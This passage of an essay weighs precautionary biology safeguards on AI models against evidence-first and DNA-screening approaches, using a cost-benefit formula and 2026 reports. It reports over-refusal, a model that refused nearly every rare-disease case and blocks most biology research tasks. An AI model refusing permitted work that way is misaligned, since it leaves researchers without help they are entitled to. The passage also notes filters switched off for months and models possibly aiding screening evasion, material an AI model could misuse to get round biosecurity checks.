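Supporters of precaution can argue that a decisive test is either unacceptable or too slow. Nobody will let novices try to build a dangerous virus, and results from even the trial with harmless materials, which ran in the summer of 2025, did not come out until 2026. Meanwhile, a developer has to decide which safeguards to release the model with.

Safeguards are worthwhile if *p* × *b* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *b* is the harm the safeguards would prevent if it is, and *c* is their cost. This is the same as *p* > *c*/*b*, so if the harm they would prevent is ten times their cost, the developer should apply them whenever *p* exceeds 10%. In the invented example, a model that passed the stand-in had a 40% chance of being dangerous. Another test that could only move that estimate to 20% or 70% would not change the decision,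 so there would be no reason to create more hazardous material by running it.

There is also some evidence that people try to misuse these models. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use "could support biological weapons development". The word "could" means their purpose is uncertain, and the case does not show how much the model would have helped them. But it suggests that a threshold that covers only novices would miss some potential misusers.

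A weakness of precaution is that a developer can justify any restriction, however small *p* is, by imagining a catastrophe that makes *b* large enough. No test result will then be reassuring enough to lift the restriction. The estimate also assumes that the safeguards work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are easier to identify than the public, but the company downgraded its February verdict after finding the gap. A developer that relies on precaution therefore has to test its safeguards as carefully as its model.

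Those who want stronger evidence first can point to the legitimate biology work that safeguards block. In one study, for example, Fable 5 refused nearly every rare-disease case. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce mistaken refusals, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing in November, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If 5.1 blocked about as often as Fable 5 did after the August change, the two cuts together removed roughly 91% of the original blocks. Anthropic says the protections in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1, so the blocks it removed in November had apparently added little safety.

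Sceptics also cite the historical record. Transformer notes that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Since thousands of trained biologists have not caused a catastrophe, it is reasonable to ask why a chatbot's help would.

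The reply is that most biologists don't want to hurt anyone, so their record reveals little about people who do but lack the skill, which models might give them. Demanding stronger evidence is reasonable only if someone can produce it safely and in time, and Ho and Berg thought the sceptics' standard might be too high for regular testing. The complaint about burden is better founded, but it is a stronger argument for narrower safeguards than for having none. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to Opus 5. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical organisations to apply for the less restricted Mythos. The fallback helps little if Opus 5 is not good enough for the work, and a small laboratory that cannot get through the vetting gains little from the offer of Mythos.

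A third group would put more effort into barriers outside the model, above all screening DNA orders. In 2017 researchers used made-to-order DNA costing about $100,000 to build a virus that is harmless to people. A supplier's check can interrupt a project like this, which no chatbot could complete alone. Screening works the same way whichever model a customer has used, including an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and it does not stop students from asking questions.

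However, screening does not cover every route to harm. Someone who obtains an existing pathogen or toxin may never order DNA. Help with planning or logistics would not pass through a DNA supplier either, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side of an attack less well. Models can also help people evade screening, although Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could not reliably produce working designs that did so. Outside barriers and model safeguards therefore protect against overlapping but different dangers.

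The overlap affects how strict a model's safeguards should be. If DNA screening and other outside barriers stopped most of the attacks that the model could assist, *b* would fall. If it fell from ten times *c* to twice *c*, safeguards would be worthwhile only when *p* exceeded 50%, and the model with a 40% chance of being dangerous would no longer need them. Developers can't count on outside barriers to stop that many attacks yet, because the new US screening policy leaves out private laboratories and individuals. Until coverage is much wider, the strongest case is for narrow safeguards on the model, with a published statement of which test result or screening improvement would lead the developer to relax them.
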